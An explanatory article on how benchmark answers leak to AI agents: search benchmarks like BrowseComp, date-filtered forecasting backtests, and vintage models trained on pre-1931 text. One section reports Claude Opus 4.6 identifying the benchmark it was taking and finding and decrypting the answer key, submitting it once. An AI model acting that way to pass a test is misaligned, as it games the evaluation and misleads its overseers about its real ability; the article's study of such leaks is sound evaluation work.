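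Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the same questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. The study reports both 65 and 78 percent as Valyu's leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. However, the standard version of PubMedQA gives the model the relevant abstract, so in a search test, finding that abstract would be much of the task.

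### Leaks in a test of searching

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. It tests search skill, so finding an obscure page is a success unless the page contains material from the benchmark itself. The designers published the answers only in encrypted form.

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) compared five openly available models on BrowseComp before and after blocking leaks. They counted a run as leaked only if its searches or page requests matched benchmark-related patterns and a judge model rated the returned content as closely matching the question.

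| Model | Leaked runs, % | Score on leaked runs, open, % | Same questions, sealed, % | Overall score, open, % | Overall score, sealed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |

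The effect on the overall score is roughly the share of leaked runs multiplied by how far the score on those questions falls. For Agents-A1, that is

0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5) ≈ 5.1 points.

Apodex-mini had leaks more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but lost less, because it could answer most of the affected questions anyway.

Pang and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because it includes their own model, Glasseeker-9B. Their model scored 61.6 percent, less than Agents-A1 scored in the open run but more than Agents-A1 scored in the sealed run. They don't report a leakage rate for Glasseeker-9B.

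### A model that identified its test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which benchmark it was taking and recovered the protected answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, Anthropic was running the model in a multi-agent configuration, in which one copy coordinates others that do the searching. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to suspect that such an oddly specific question came from an exam or a benchmark. It considered several known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, then found and decrypted the answers. It checked the recovered answer with an ordinary search in one run and submitted it directly in the other.

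In another 16 runs, the model tried the same strategy but failed because of technical obstacles, such as sites that required a login. In four cases, it kept looking for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. According to Anthropic, this was the first documented case of a model identifying an evaluation without knowing in advance which one it was taking. The company doesn't consider the behavior an alignment failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. But it said the runs raise concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task.

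Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, lists 11 flagged problems in the multi-agent runs. Two were the recoveries, and in the other nine the model came across answers that people had published in sources such as papers and posts.

Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and ran the 11 problems again. The model still solved eight of them, so its multi-agent score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In the single-agent runs, a better detection method found three leaks that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic marked those answers wrong without running the problems again, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. This second correction is probably too large, since the model might have solved some of the three without the leaks. If Anthropic had also marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have fallen to about 85.9 percent.

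Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, depended more on the leaks. Anthropic flagged 11 problems in its multi-agent runs as well, and the model solved only five of them once the leaks were gone. Its score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent. In the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked nine answers wrong, and the score fell from 74.72 to 74.01 percent.

The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 showed the unusual behavior 0.87 percent of the time with several agents and 0.24 percent with one. These rates match the 11 and three flagged problems, so they seem to include ordinary leaks and don't measure how often the model deliberately looked for the answers. Teams of agents may have more leaks simply because they search more.

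### Traces from earlier runs

Anthropic found another channel in the same investigation. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent public page for each search made on them, with the query in the page's address. When an agent searches such a site for part of a BrowseComp question, a search engine may show the resulting page to later agents. One agent worked this out and noted that "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle".

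*Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares these pages to the scent trails of ants. Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared environment stigmergy. The pages can show how earlier agents broke up the problem and what they guessed, though they may not contain an answer. Agents facing the same question tend to write similar queries, so a later agent is fairly likely to find these pages.

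It's unclear how much this helps. A reader of the post asked what an agent could do with knowing that others had searched for the same thing. An agent can learn little from a plain copy of the question except that it is probably in a test. But if an earlier agent searched for the clues together with its best guess, the resulting page links the question to a candidate answer. That page leaks useful information if earlier agents usually guess right, but it can mislead the next agent if they guess wrong. According to the post, Anthropic didn't give enough detail to tell whether agents that found such pages settled on the same search paths faster. No one has published a score correction for the traces alone.

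The traces do make runs less independent. Each run can add pages, so a model tested later may encounter more of them. The post suggests searching the sites that create such pages before releasing a benchmark, then monitoring them as people run it. Another option is to route agents' searches through a system that can't write to the public web.

Evaluators can also expose answers by deliberately publishing full records of their tests, which makes existing scores easier to verify but can make later ones less reliable. Pang and colleagues found agents reading earlier agents' published solution records, among other leaks. Han and colleagues warn that sharing search logs can spread benchmark data beyond its original source, yet they released their complete logs so that others could audit the results.

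### Blocklists, encryption and marker strings

A blocklist stops an agent's search tool from returning certain pages and its browser from opening them. Anthropic's blocklist for Opus 4.6 on HLE blocks any address containing one of about 27 patterns. Some patterns cover whole websites, including Hugging Face and several homework-help sites, while others cover a single paper, forum thread or post on X. These narrow entries show the method's weakness, since someone has to know about a leak before blocking it, and the same text at a new address gets through. A blocklist is even less suitable for the traces, because the agents keep creating new addresses.

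Anthropic therefore also had another model review every HLE transcript, and people checked the ones it flagged. This catches leaks from unlisted sites, but only after the run, and the reviewer can miss some. An improved version of the reviewer later found three more cases, which lowered the HLE score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the same combination for HLE. For the multi-agent BrowseComp runs, where ten agents reached 93.6 percent, Anthropic scanned the records afterwards and counted every flagged problem as wrong.

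Pang and colleagues filter the agent's queries as well as the results, so a search for the benchmark by name fails before it returns anything. They also restrict access to files on the test machine. An agent could still find the answer with a query that doesn't mention the benchmark.

Broad filters can remove legitimate evidence too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested an extreme case by removing everything that supported the correct answers from a fixed document collection. Six models searching the remaining documents got an average of 6.2 percent of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1 percent without tools. Misleading documents apparently drew them away from answers they already knew. An ordinary blocklist removes far less, but part of any fall in score after blocking may come from lost evidence.

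Encrypting the answers keeps readable text out of search engines, which prevents models from finding the answers by accident and prevents ordinary copying into training data. But other evaluators need to decrypt a public benchmark to use it, so BrowseComp's designers also published the means to decrypt it. This was enough protection while models could only read web pages. In August 2025, Han and colleagues warned that more capable agents might get past simple encryption, and Opus 4.6 did so within a year. Encryption also doesn't help when a paper prints a question with its answer.

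Requiring people to register before downloading a dataset has a similar limit. HLE and GPQA both required this on Hugging Face, but the leaks Han and colleagues found came from copies that other users had uploaded without the requirement. The team asked for several of these copies to be removed or restricted.

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique piece of text that designers put in a dataset so that AI developers can recognize the dataset and leave it out of their training data. It doesn't stop a search tool from returning a page that contains the dataset, unless evaluators add a filter that looks for the string. Neither safeguard catches copies that lack the string, and Han and colleagues found users who had removed it from HLE and GPQA before re-uploading them.

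None of these measures removes answers that a model already knows. In tests by Pang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28 percent of BrowseComp questions without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5 percent right in at least one of four attempts. The models needn't have trained on the benchmark to do this, because a model with broad knowledge can guess an answer and use the web only to confirm it.

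*LiveBrowseComp* consists of 335 new questions, each depending on a little-known fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every tested model scored below 2 percent. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although the two sets took people about the same effort. The new questions are available on Hugging Face, so evaluators have to block that page. The facts will also not be new to models trained later.

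## Forecasting tests set in the past

Nobody can look up the answer to a real forecasting question, because the event hasn't happened yet, but evaluators have to wait weeks or months for the results. Many researchers therefore use backtesting, also known as retrodiction or pastcasting. They collect questions about events that have already happened, choose an earlier cutoff date, and ask a model to forecast as if that date were today, using only sources from before it. They can then score the forecasts at once.

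Backtesting also makes a test repeatable. FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting agents, points out that with live questions, a developer can't run last quarter again with the old prompt. If the score improves after a prompt change, the developer can't tell whether the new prompt helped or the new questions were easier. In a backtest, the developer can test both prompts on the same questions.

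### The Brier score

Most of these tests report the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability the forecaster gives to "yes", and let *y* be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The score is

(p − y)²,

averaged over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives an 80 percent chance that a central bank will raise interest rates. If the bank raises them, the model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the model scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25 on every question, whatever happens, so 0.25 is the usual reference for a forecaster with no information.

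The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of "yes" is *q*, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast *p* equals the true chance *q*. The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event itself, which skill cannot remove. A leak can remove it because *q* is either 0 or 1 for someone who has read the outcome.

Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare because they depend on how often the events happen. If events happen 5 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 5 percent averages 0.0475 (0 is perfect) without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't.

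### What date filters let through

The simplest way to enforce a cutoff date is to ask a search engine for older pages only. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested ten models on questions from prediction markets, relied on such a filter. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, and the price of a contract serves as a probability.)

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited this method on 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and the team ran them with the date limit set to the day the question opened. They fetched 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after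 the cutoff date.

Some of that information was harmless, such as a newer copyright year. The team therefore had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, grade each page from 0 to 4. The model received the question, the correct answer and the cutoff date.

| Grade | What the later information does | Google, % of questions with a page at this grade or higher | DuckDuckGo, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or there is none | | |
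| 1 | Concerns the topic but doesn't help | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| 2 | Hints vaguely at the outcome | 94.1 | 96.1 |
| 3 | Allows a strong inference, or settles part of the question | 71.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0 | 54.8 |

Two people graded 134 of the pages to check the model. It gave the same grade as they did 76.1 percent of the time, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.85 out of 1, so most disagreements were between neighboring grades. The model's F1 score for grade 4 was 0.82. This score combines the share of the model's 4s that the people also graded 4 with the share of the people's 4s that the model also graded 4.

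That is good accuracy for single pages, but the percentages of questions are very sensitive to false alarms, because each question has about 100 chances to produce one. If the judge wrongly gave a grade of 4 to one clean page in 200, the share of questions with at least one such error would be about

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

A check of 134 pages, chosen to include every grade, can't rule out an error rate that low, so the 41 percent is less certain than the agreement figures suggest.

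Leaks were more common for questions with older cutoff dates. About 46 percent of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with about 27 percent for 2025 questions, probably because website owners had more time to update pages after the earlier cutoffs.

### How later facts get into old pages

Editors can update a page without changing its address or its original date. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date-filtered search returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but had since been updated with launches up to 2023. Other pages update automatically. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for a share, which has an old date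 but includes prices up to the present.

The text around an article can also leak information. For the same missile question, El Lahib and colleagues found an article from 2016 whose own text contained nothing new, but the website had added a list of related articles, and one snippet reported a launch in December 2023.

Sometimes the date on a page is wrong. Another question, from November 2021, was whether any more countries would join NATO before 2024. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A program that checked the dates printed on pages would have let this page through.

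What a page omits can also be informative. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one. El Lahib and colleagues scored such pages no higher than 3, since an omission is weaker evidence than a statement.

### What the leaked pages did to forecasts

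To measure the effect on forecasts, the team tested gpt-oss-120b on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all newer than its training data. The model's average Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only the pages graded 0 (about 74 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages graded 3 or 4 (about five per question).

The median scores better reflect a typical question. Without pages, the median was 0.090, which is what a forecaster gets by giving the correct answer a 70 percent chance. With the strongly leaking pages, it was 0.014, which corresponds to a chance of about 88 percent.

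The team chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page graded 4, so the fall of 0.136 doesn't apply to backtests in general. If the same gain applied to the 41 percent of questions with a revealed answer and the others gained nothing, the average score would fall by about

0.41 × 0.136 ≈ 0.06.

Even that may be too high for a working agent. The experiment gave the model only the leaking pages, while an agent would find them among dozens of clean ones and might not open them.

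Another problem is that the judge had the correct answers and was the same model as the forecaster. If it wrongly flagged some genuinely old pages because they pointed to the right outcome, those pages would improve the forecasts without any leak. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using a different model as the judge in future audits.

### Leaks that remain when every page is old

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several leaks that checking pages can't prevent.

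A search engine ranks old pages with today's software, which reflects what people have since found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got articles about American politics, including one on how the Electoral College works. The date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Even if a page is old, its high position is a clue that the subject will matter later. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018 to compare.

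The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A researcher collecting settled questions in 2025 can include this one only because she died, since otherwise it would still be open. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset had settled early in this way, and that at least 10 percent of another were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

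Questions written from news articles have a related bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand, so the question suggests that the answer is yes. To test how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset and gave it no documents. It answered up to 80 percent of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

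The choice of questions can bias a test even when the archive contains nothing from after the cutoff. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket and lets models read only Reddit posts from before each cutoff date. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), Hindcast keeps only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that later won. A model could then do well by following the majority of posts, which would be less reliable on an ordinary set of questions. Wang and colleagues admit that some of their own questions were written while the outcomes were visible.

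### What the model and its prompt already contain

A backtest also assumes that the model learned nothing about the events in training. Developers publish training cutoff dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The model answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may not be a leak, because in October the press had already discussed a possible meeting, and the model could have guessed the day. It is safest to assume that the training data could include anything published before the model's release.

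Even a cutoff set at the model's release date doesn't rule out leaks from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Anthropic reportedly wrote in the Claude app's system prompt that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes correcting scores for what a model has memorized. It compares the model's errors on questions settled before and after its training cutoff, adjusting for differences in difficulty with information such as the crowd's forecast at the time.

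Human forecasts are another problem when the aim is to compare models with people. A model that finds a prediction market's price on the cutoff date can copy it and appear to match human forecasters, even though the price contains no information about later events. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, tested some models with the market price in their prompts, and the best had a Brier score of 0.109 on the market questions. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, calculated that the price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have scored better by repeating it. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving models past prices and measuring how much the models improve on those prices.

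### Conflicting estimates of the damage

Alur and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Bridgewater, also provide the best evidence that leaks can have little effect on scores. They ran their own forecasting agent on past ForecastBench questions, had a judge model check the search results, and estimated that 1.65 percent contained later information. Dropping everything the judge flagged changed the agent's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they replaced the forecast with 50 percent on every question with five or more flags, the score was 0.1166.

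However, their judge missed nine of the 25 leaks that people found when checking 502 of its decisions. A live test shows more clearly that the agent's skill didn't depend on leaks, because the agent made its forecasts before the markets closed. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the agent scored 0.1002 and the market 0.1111, though the sample is too small to show that the agent was better than the market.

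The 1.65 percent is also closer to El Lahib and colleagues' findings than it first appears. On their 93 questions, only 2.6 of roughly 100 pages per question revealed the answer. A few such pages are enough to spoil a question if the agent reads them, and how often it does depends on the agent and its search service.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared searches made before and after the same events. Starting in September 2026, they recorded every two days what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions. After the markets settled, they took 60 of the questions and repeated the last searches made before each event, adding a date filter. One of the four services had no suitable filter. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results.

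| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated, % | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before the event | 10 | 0.224 |
| Serper, repeated with date filter | 43 | 0.194 |
| Tavily, repeated with date filter | 60 | 0.137 |
| Exa, repeated with date filter | 92 | 0.080 |

Most of the 10 percent for the recorded results was false alarms or outcomes that were already practically public, such as a film whose review score had passed the required level. The improvement for Serper, which returns Google's results, could be due to chance, but the other two improvements are too large for that. On all 144 settled questions, the market's last price scored 0.176, and none of the tested models beat it using recorded evidence. A model that scored 0.080 in a backtest would look far better than the market, even though it had mostly been reading the outcomes.

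Exa's filter removed every page dated after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61 percent of its results. Removing all undated pages would discard a lot of material, since only 37 percent of the documents Tao and colleagues collected had a publication date.

These leak rates are probably higher than those in most backtests. The repeated searches came from the last collection before each event, so the filter often had to separate pages written only a day or two apart. Most of the questions were about sports and culture, where websites often rewrite a game preview as a report of the result.

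### Frozen snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of web pages saved before the outcome is known. In ForecastGym, using a snapshot removed the false gain but kept the real benefit of searching. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.300 without evidence and 0.218 with the recorded search results.

When Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) created each question in *Bench to the Future*, they saved tens of thousands of pages for agents to search offline. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition with 1,417 questions from October 2025. The best single agent on that edition, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131. The third edition has 1,907 questions, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page.

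Saved pages can't gain new paragraphs or sidebars, but the ranking of search results can still leak information about later events. The search tool for the first two editions ranks results with a live Google search, then drops any page outside the snapshot. Its developers acknowledge that this might favor pages that later events made prominent.

An agent searching saved pages can also miss evidence, because it can find only what somebody saved. When Tao and colleagues examined the cases where models did much worse than the market, the most common cause was public information missing from the recorded results. In Hindcast, searching made forecasts worse where the Reddit archive contained only speculation. Pages for specific questions have to be saved while those questions are open, which takes planning but needn't be expensive. Tao and colleagues paid about $130 for their 14,377 searches.

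Wang and colleagues avoid the planning by using a general archive of about 20 million saved news pages, plus old versions of Wikipedia articles, so they can write questions for any past date it covers. *FutureSim* (2026) uses a similar news archive but releases the articles to agents day by day, with web search and download commands disabled.

### Simpler search methods

Paleka and colleagues suggest using older search models or simple methods based on word counts to keep later events from affecting the ranking. Wang and colleagues use BM25, a formula that ranks documents by how often they contain the query's words, giving more weight to rare words. They calculate these weights only from documents dated before the cutoff, so the ranking can't reflect anything that happened later.

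BM25 can miss a relevant article that uses different words from the query. In a test by Tao and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.249 when it searched its accumulated evidence with BM25 and 0.227 when it reread all of it. That difference could be due to chance.

Even with BM25, an archive can provide most of the benefit of searching. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 questions, with the archive alone and with the archive plus web pages screened for later information. On average, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from using both. GPT-6 Astra's results correspond to Brier scores of 0.209 without tools, 0.180 with the archive and 0.173 with both. This result is more encouraging than El Lahib and colleagues' finding that clean pages hardly helped, though Wang and colleagues used newer models that chose their own searches.

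### Screening the live web

Screening lets the agent search the live web but checks each page before the agent sees it. In Chai and colleagues' system, a language model removes any search result or page that reveals the answer or contains information from after the cutoff date. On 61 past questions from the live benchmark FutureX, this lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. The unscreened run had no date limit, so the drop measures the effect of open web search rather than the failures of a date filter. Chai and colleagues also report that scores with screening correlate strongly with scores on live questions.

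Wang and colleagues' screening model has access to the correct answer, which can distort the evidence. They note that it withheld a prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction was right. Screening can also make a question too easy. Paleka and colleagues describe an old article that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher corrected it. A filter removes the corrected version, so the tested model never sees the misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time might have believed.

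Wang and colleagues use a screening model that is given neither the question nor the answer and checks only whether the text was public before the cutoff date. It withheld 16 percent of about 300,000 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages more thoroughly, it found later information in 14 that had passed the quick review. All eight models scored slightly higher with only the screened web than with only the archive, either because the web has better coverage or because a few leaks remained.

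Screening search results can be one of several safeguards against leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a search engine's date filter with a model that checks the results. It also limits other data tools to the cutoff date and blocks the websites used to settle the questions.

### Live questions

ForecastBench and FutureX avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. They mainly need a deadline for forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent entered in both, excludes any forecast finished after ForecastBench's deadline, because the agent could have looked up the outcome by then. Agents can still find and copy human forecasts unless the designers block access to those forecasts.

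Live tests are slow even when the events will happen soon. FutureX publishes new questions every week and returns results about two weeks after a team submits its forecasts. ForecastBench accepts at most three entries per team in each round, which leaves little room for testing variations. Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. When each agent runs its own searches, the score also doesn't show whether a good forecast came from better evidence or better reasoning.

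Frozen tests give faster and more comparable results, but newer models may already know the answers. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on their questions from October 2025. Paleka and colleagues observed that developers were releasing models sooner after the end of their training data, which leaves fewer events with known outcomes that a new model couldn't have learned about in training. To avoid this problem, some researchers train models only on old text.

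## Models trained only on old text

Historical or vintage language models are trained only on text written before a chosen cutoff date. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 cannot have memorized who won the 1936 US presidential election. Ordinary models have uncertain cutoff dates, but a developer who builds a model from scratch can choose every document in its training data. Some researchers want to test whether historical models can make scientific discoveries that people made only after the cutoff date, which is harder than forecasting.

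### The Einstein test

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes a test in which developers first submit their system's design and training method to a committee. The committee then names a past discovery, such as special relativity, and assembles the data available before it. After training on this data, the system receives the questions that puzzled scientists at the time. It can request experiments, and a separate team supplies the results of any that were possible in that period. To pass, the system must produce ideas formally equivalent to the original discovery.

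Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test with a cutoff of 1911, to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. With that cutoff, the training text could include special relativity, which dates from 1905.

Benrimoh and colleagues want no later knowledge in the training data and no hint in the prompt of the solution, or even that a solution exists. They also say the training should not favor data that turned out to matter, which they call a "guiding hand". These rules are hard to follow. For example, one question they propose for the relativity test is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had measured this in 1905, and it is a consequence of Einstein's theory, so the question already contains part of the answer.

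A pass would be strong evidence of creative ability, but a failure would be much weaker evidence against it. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that a system might fail because the old data is too sparse but still be able to make discoveries with today's data.

### Old documents that contain newer text

The largest vintage model described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

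Some documents have the wrong date in the catalog. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause in the training data for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Most of the text came from scanned books in Harvard's library, where each item has a primary date. For a book, this is the year of printing, but for a journal or an annual series, it can be the year the series began. The date filter therefore let through a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. The volume mentions the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918, and the model could give that year when asked. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a volume of the US House of Representatives' journal, which began in 1789.

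A document with the right date can also contain later text, because editors add introductions and footnotes to old books, and libraries and scanning companies add text of their own. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

Modern information can also enter through the software that turns scanned pages into text. Newer programs built on vision-language models, which process images as well as text, sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. Older programs are less accurate, and their many mistakes slow down learning. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on the older programs' output reached only 30 percent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Levine and colleagues are building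 their own recognition system for historical documents to avoid having to choose between noisy text and text that may contain modern facts.

They also filtered the collection with a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. It checked for n-grams (short sequences of words) that would be out of place before 1931 and classified each document as a whole. A footnote is a tiny part of a long book, so this kind of filter could easily miss one.

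Later text got into talkie's training data. An early version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, his program of economic reforms. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

### Measuring what got through

Both teams checked their models by measuring how much descriptions of historical events surprise them. The usual measure is bits per byte:

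bits per byte = −Σ ln p(token) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token of the description before seeing it, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The result is low when the model predicts the text well. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie, before any training in conversation, averaged 1.14 for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. This suggests that the cutoff is real, but an average over hundreds of events can hide a few later ones that the model predicts well.

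Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models directly about 1,744 events. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave the answers a strict score, which required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, and a relaxed score, which did not require the year. The table gives relaxed scores, including those for GPT-1900, a smaller model by Michael Hla with a cutoff of 1900.

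| Model | Events before the cutoff, % recalled | Events after the cutoff, % recalled |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before conversation training | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| talkie, after conversation training | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, trained on 287,860 question-answer pairs | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, after conversation training | 13.5 | 0.2 |

For talkie, 0.9 percent is about nine of 1,025 later events, and the figure rounds to zero under the strict score. Some of the nine may be lucky guesses, since each question described the event and a model could infer something true from the description.

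These low rates are reassuring about the collection as a whole, but less so for a test of discovery. Even after training in conversation, talkie failed to recall almost half of the earlier events, though it had probably read about many of them, so it could also have read about a later event and failed to recall it. In a discovery test, one misdated physics textbook could contain the whole answer. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an article in *Nature*, the 1930 model can sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s.

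### Modern models as teachers

After its first training, a language model can only continue a text. Developers usually teach it to answer questions by training it on example conversations, but modern examples would bring in modern knowledge and manners. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. These were not enough, so they also used two modern Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers, and training made the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In a last round, they trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

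A judge can pass knowledge to a model through ratings alone. Suppose a model trained only on old text gives two explanations of an experiment, one of which resembles quantum theory. A judge familiar with quantum theory may rate that one higher, and training then makes similar explanations more likely. After thousands of such ratings, the model may tend to produce ideas that appear nowhere in its training documents. Searching those documents would not reveal the leak, because the information came in through the ratings.

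Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback gives talkie anachronistic habits. The 7-billion-parameter version talked in lists afterward, like a web article. They have less reason to suspect that Claude taught talkie many facts about later events. Recall of later events tripled after the conversation training, but recall of earlier events grew sixfold, so the training may simply have made talkie better at expressing what it already knew. The team hopes to use vintage models as judges for later versions.

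TypewriterLM's developers placed tighter limits on the answers used in training. Apart from a short list of common function words such as "the" and "this", an answer could contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913. Modern knowledge was harder to keep out of the questions. Claude Opus wrote those for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for it. The team then trained its own historical model to write the rest. A modern model still chose which question-and-answer pairs to keep, but it could not add its own vocabulary to the answers.

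### The modern twin and the Python test

When a vintage model does badly on a test, the cause might be its old text or its small size. To separate the two, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computing. On average, talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 cut the difference roughly in half. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and on working with numbers.

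The twin rules out size and computing as explanations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of withholding modern knowledge, because the old text also has more transcription errors and covers different subjects. Levine and colleagues suspect that the errors and the different subjects account for part of the remaining difference.

They used similar pairs of models to test whether a vintage model can learn to write Python, a language created decades after the cutoff. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as examples, followed by a problem from a standard programming test. A problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, although larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones.

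Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". This is too strong for history, since information about the Second World War leaked into talkie, but it is more plausible for Python, because a model wouldn't learn to program from a few stray documents about the United Nations. The examples in the prompt do show what Python looks like, but this is allowed because the test is whether the model can learn from them.

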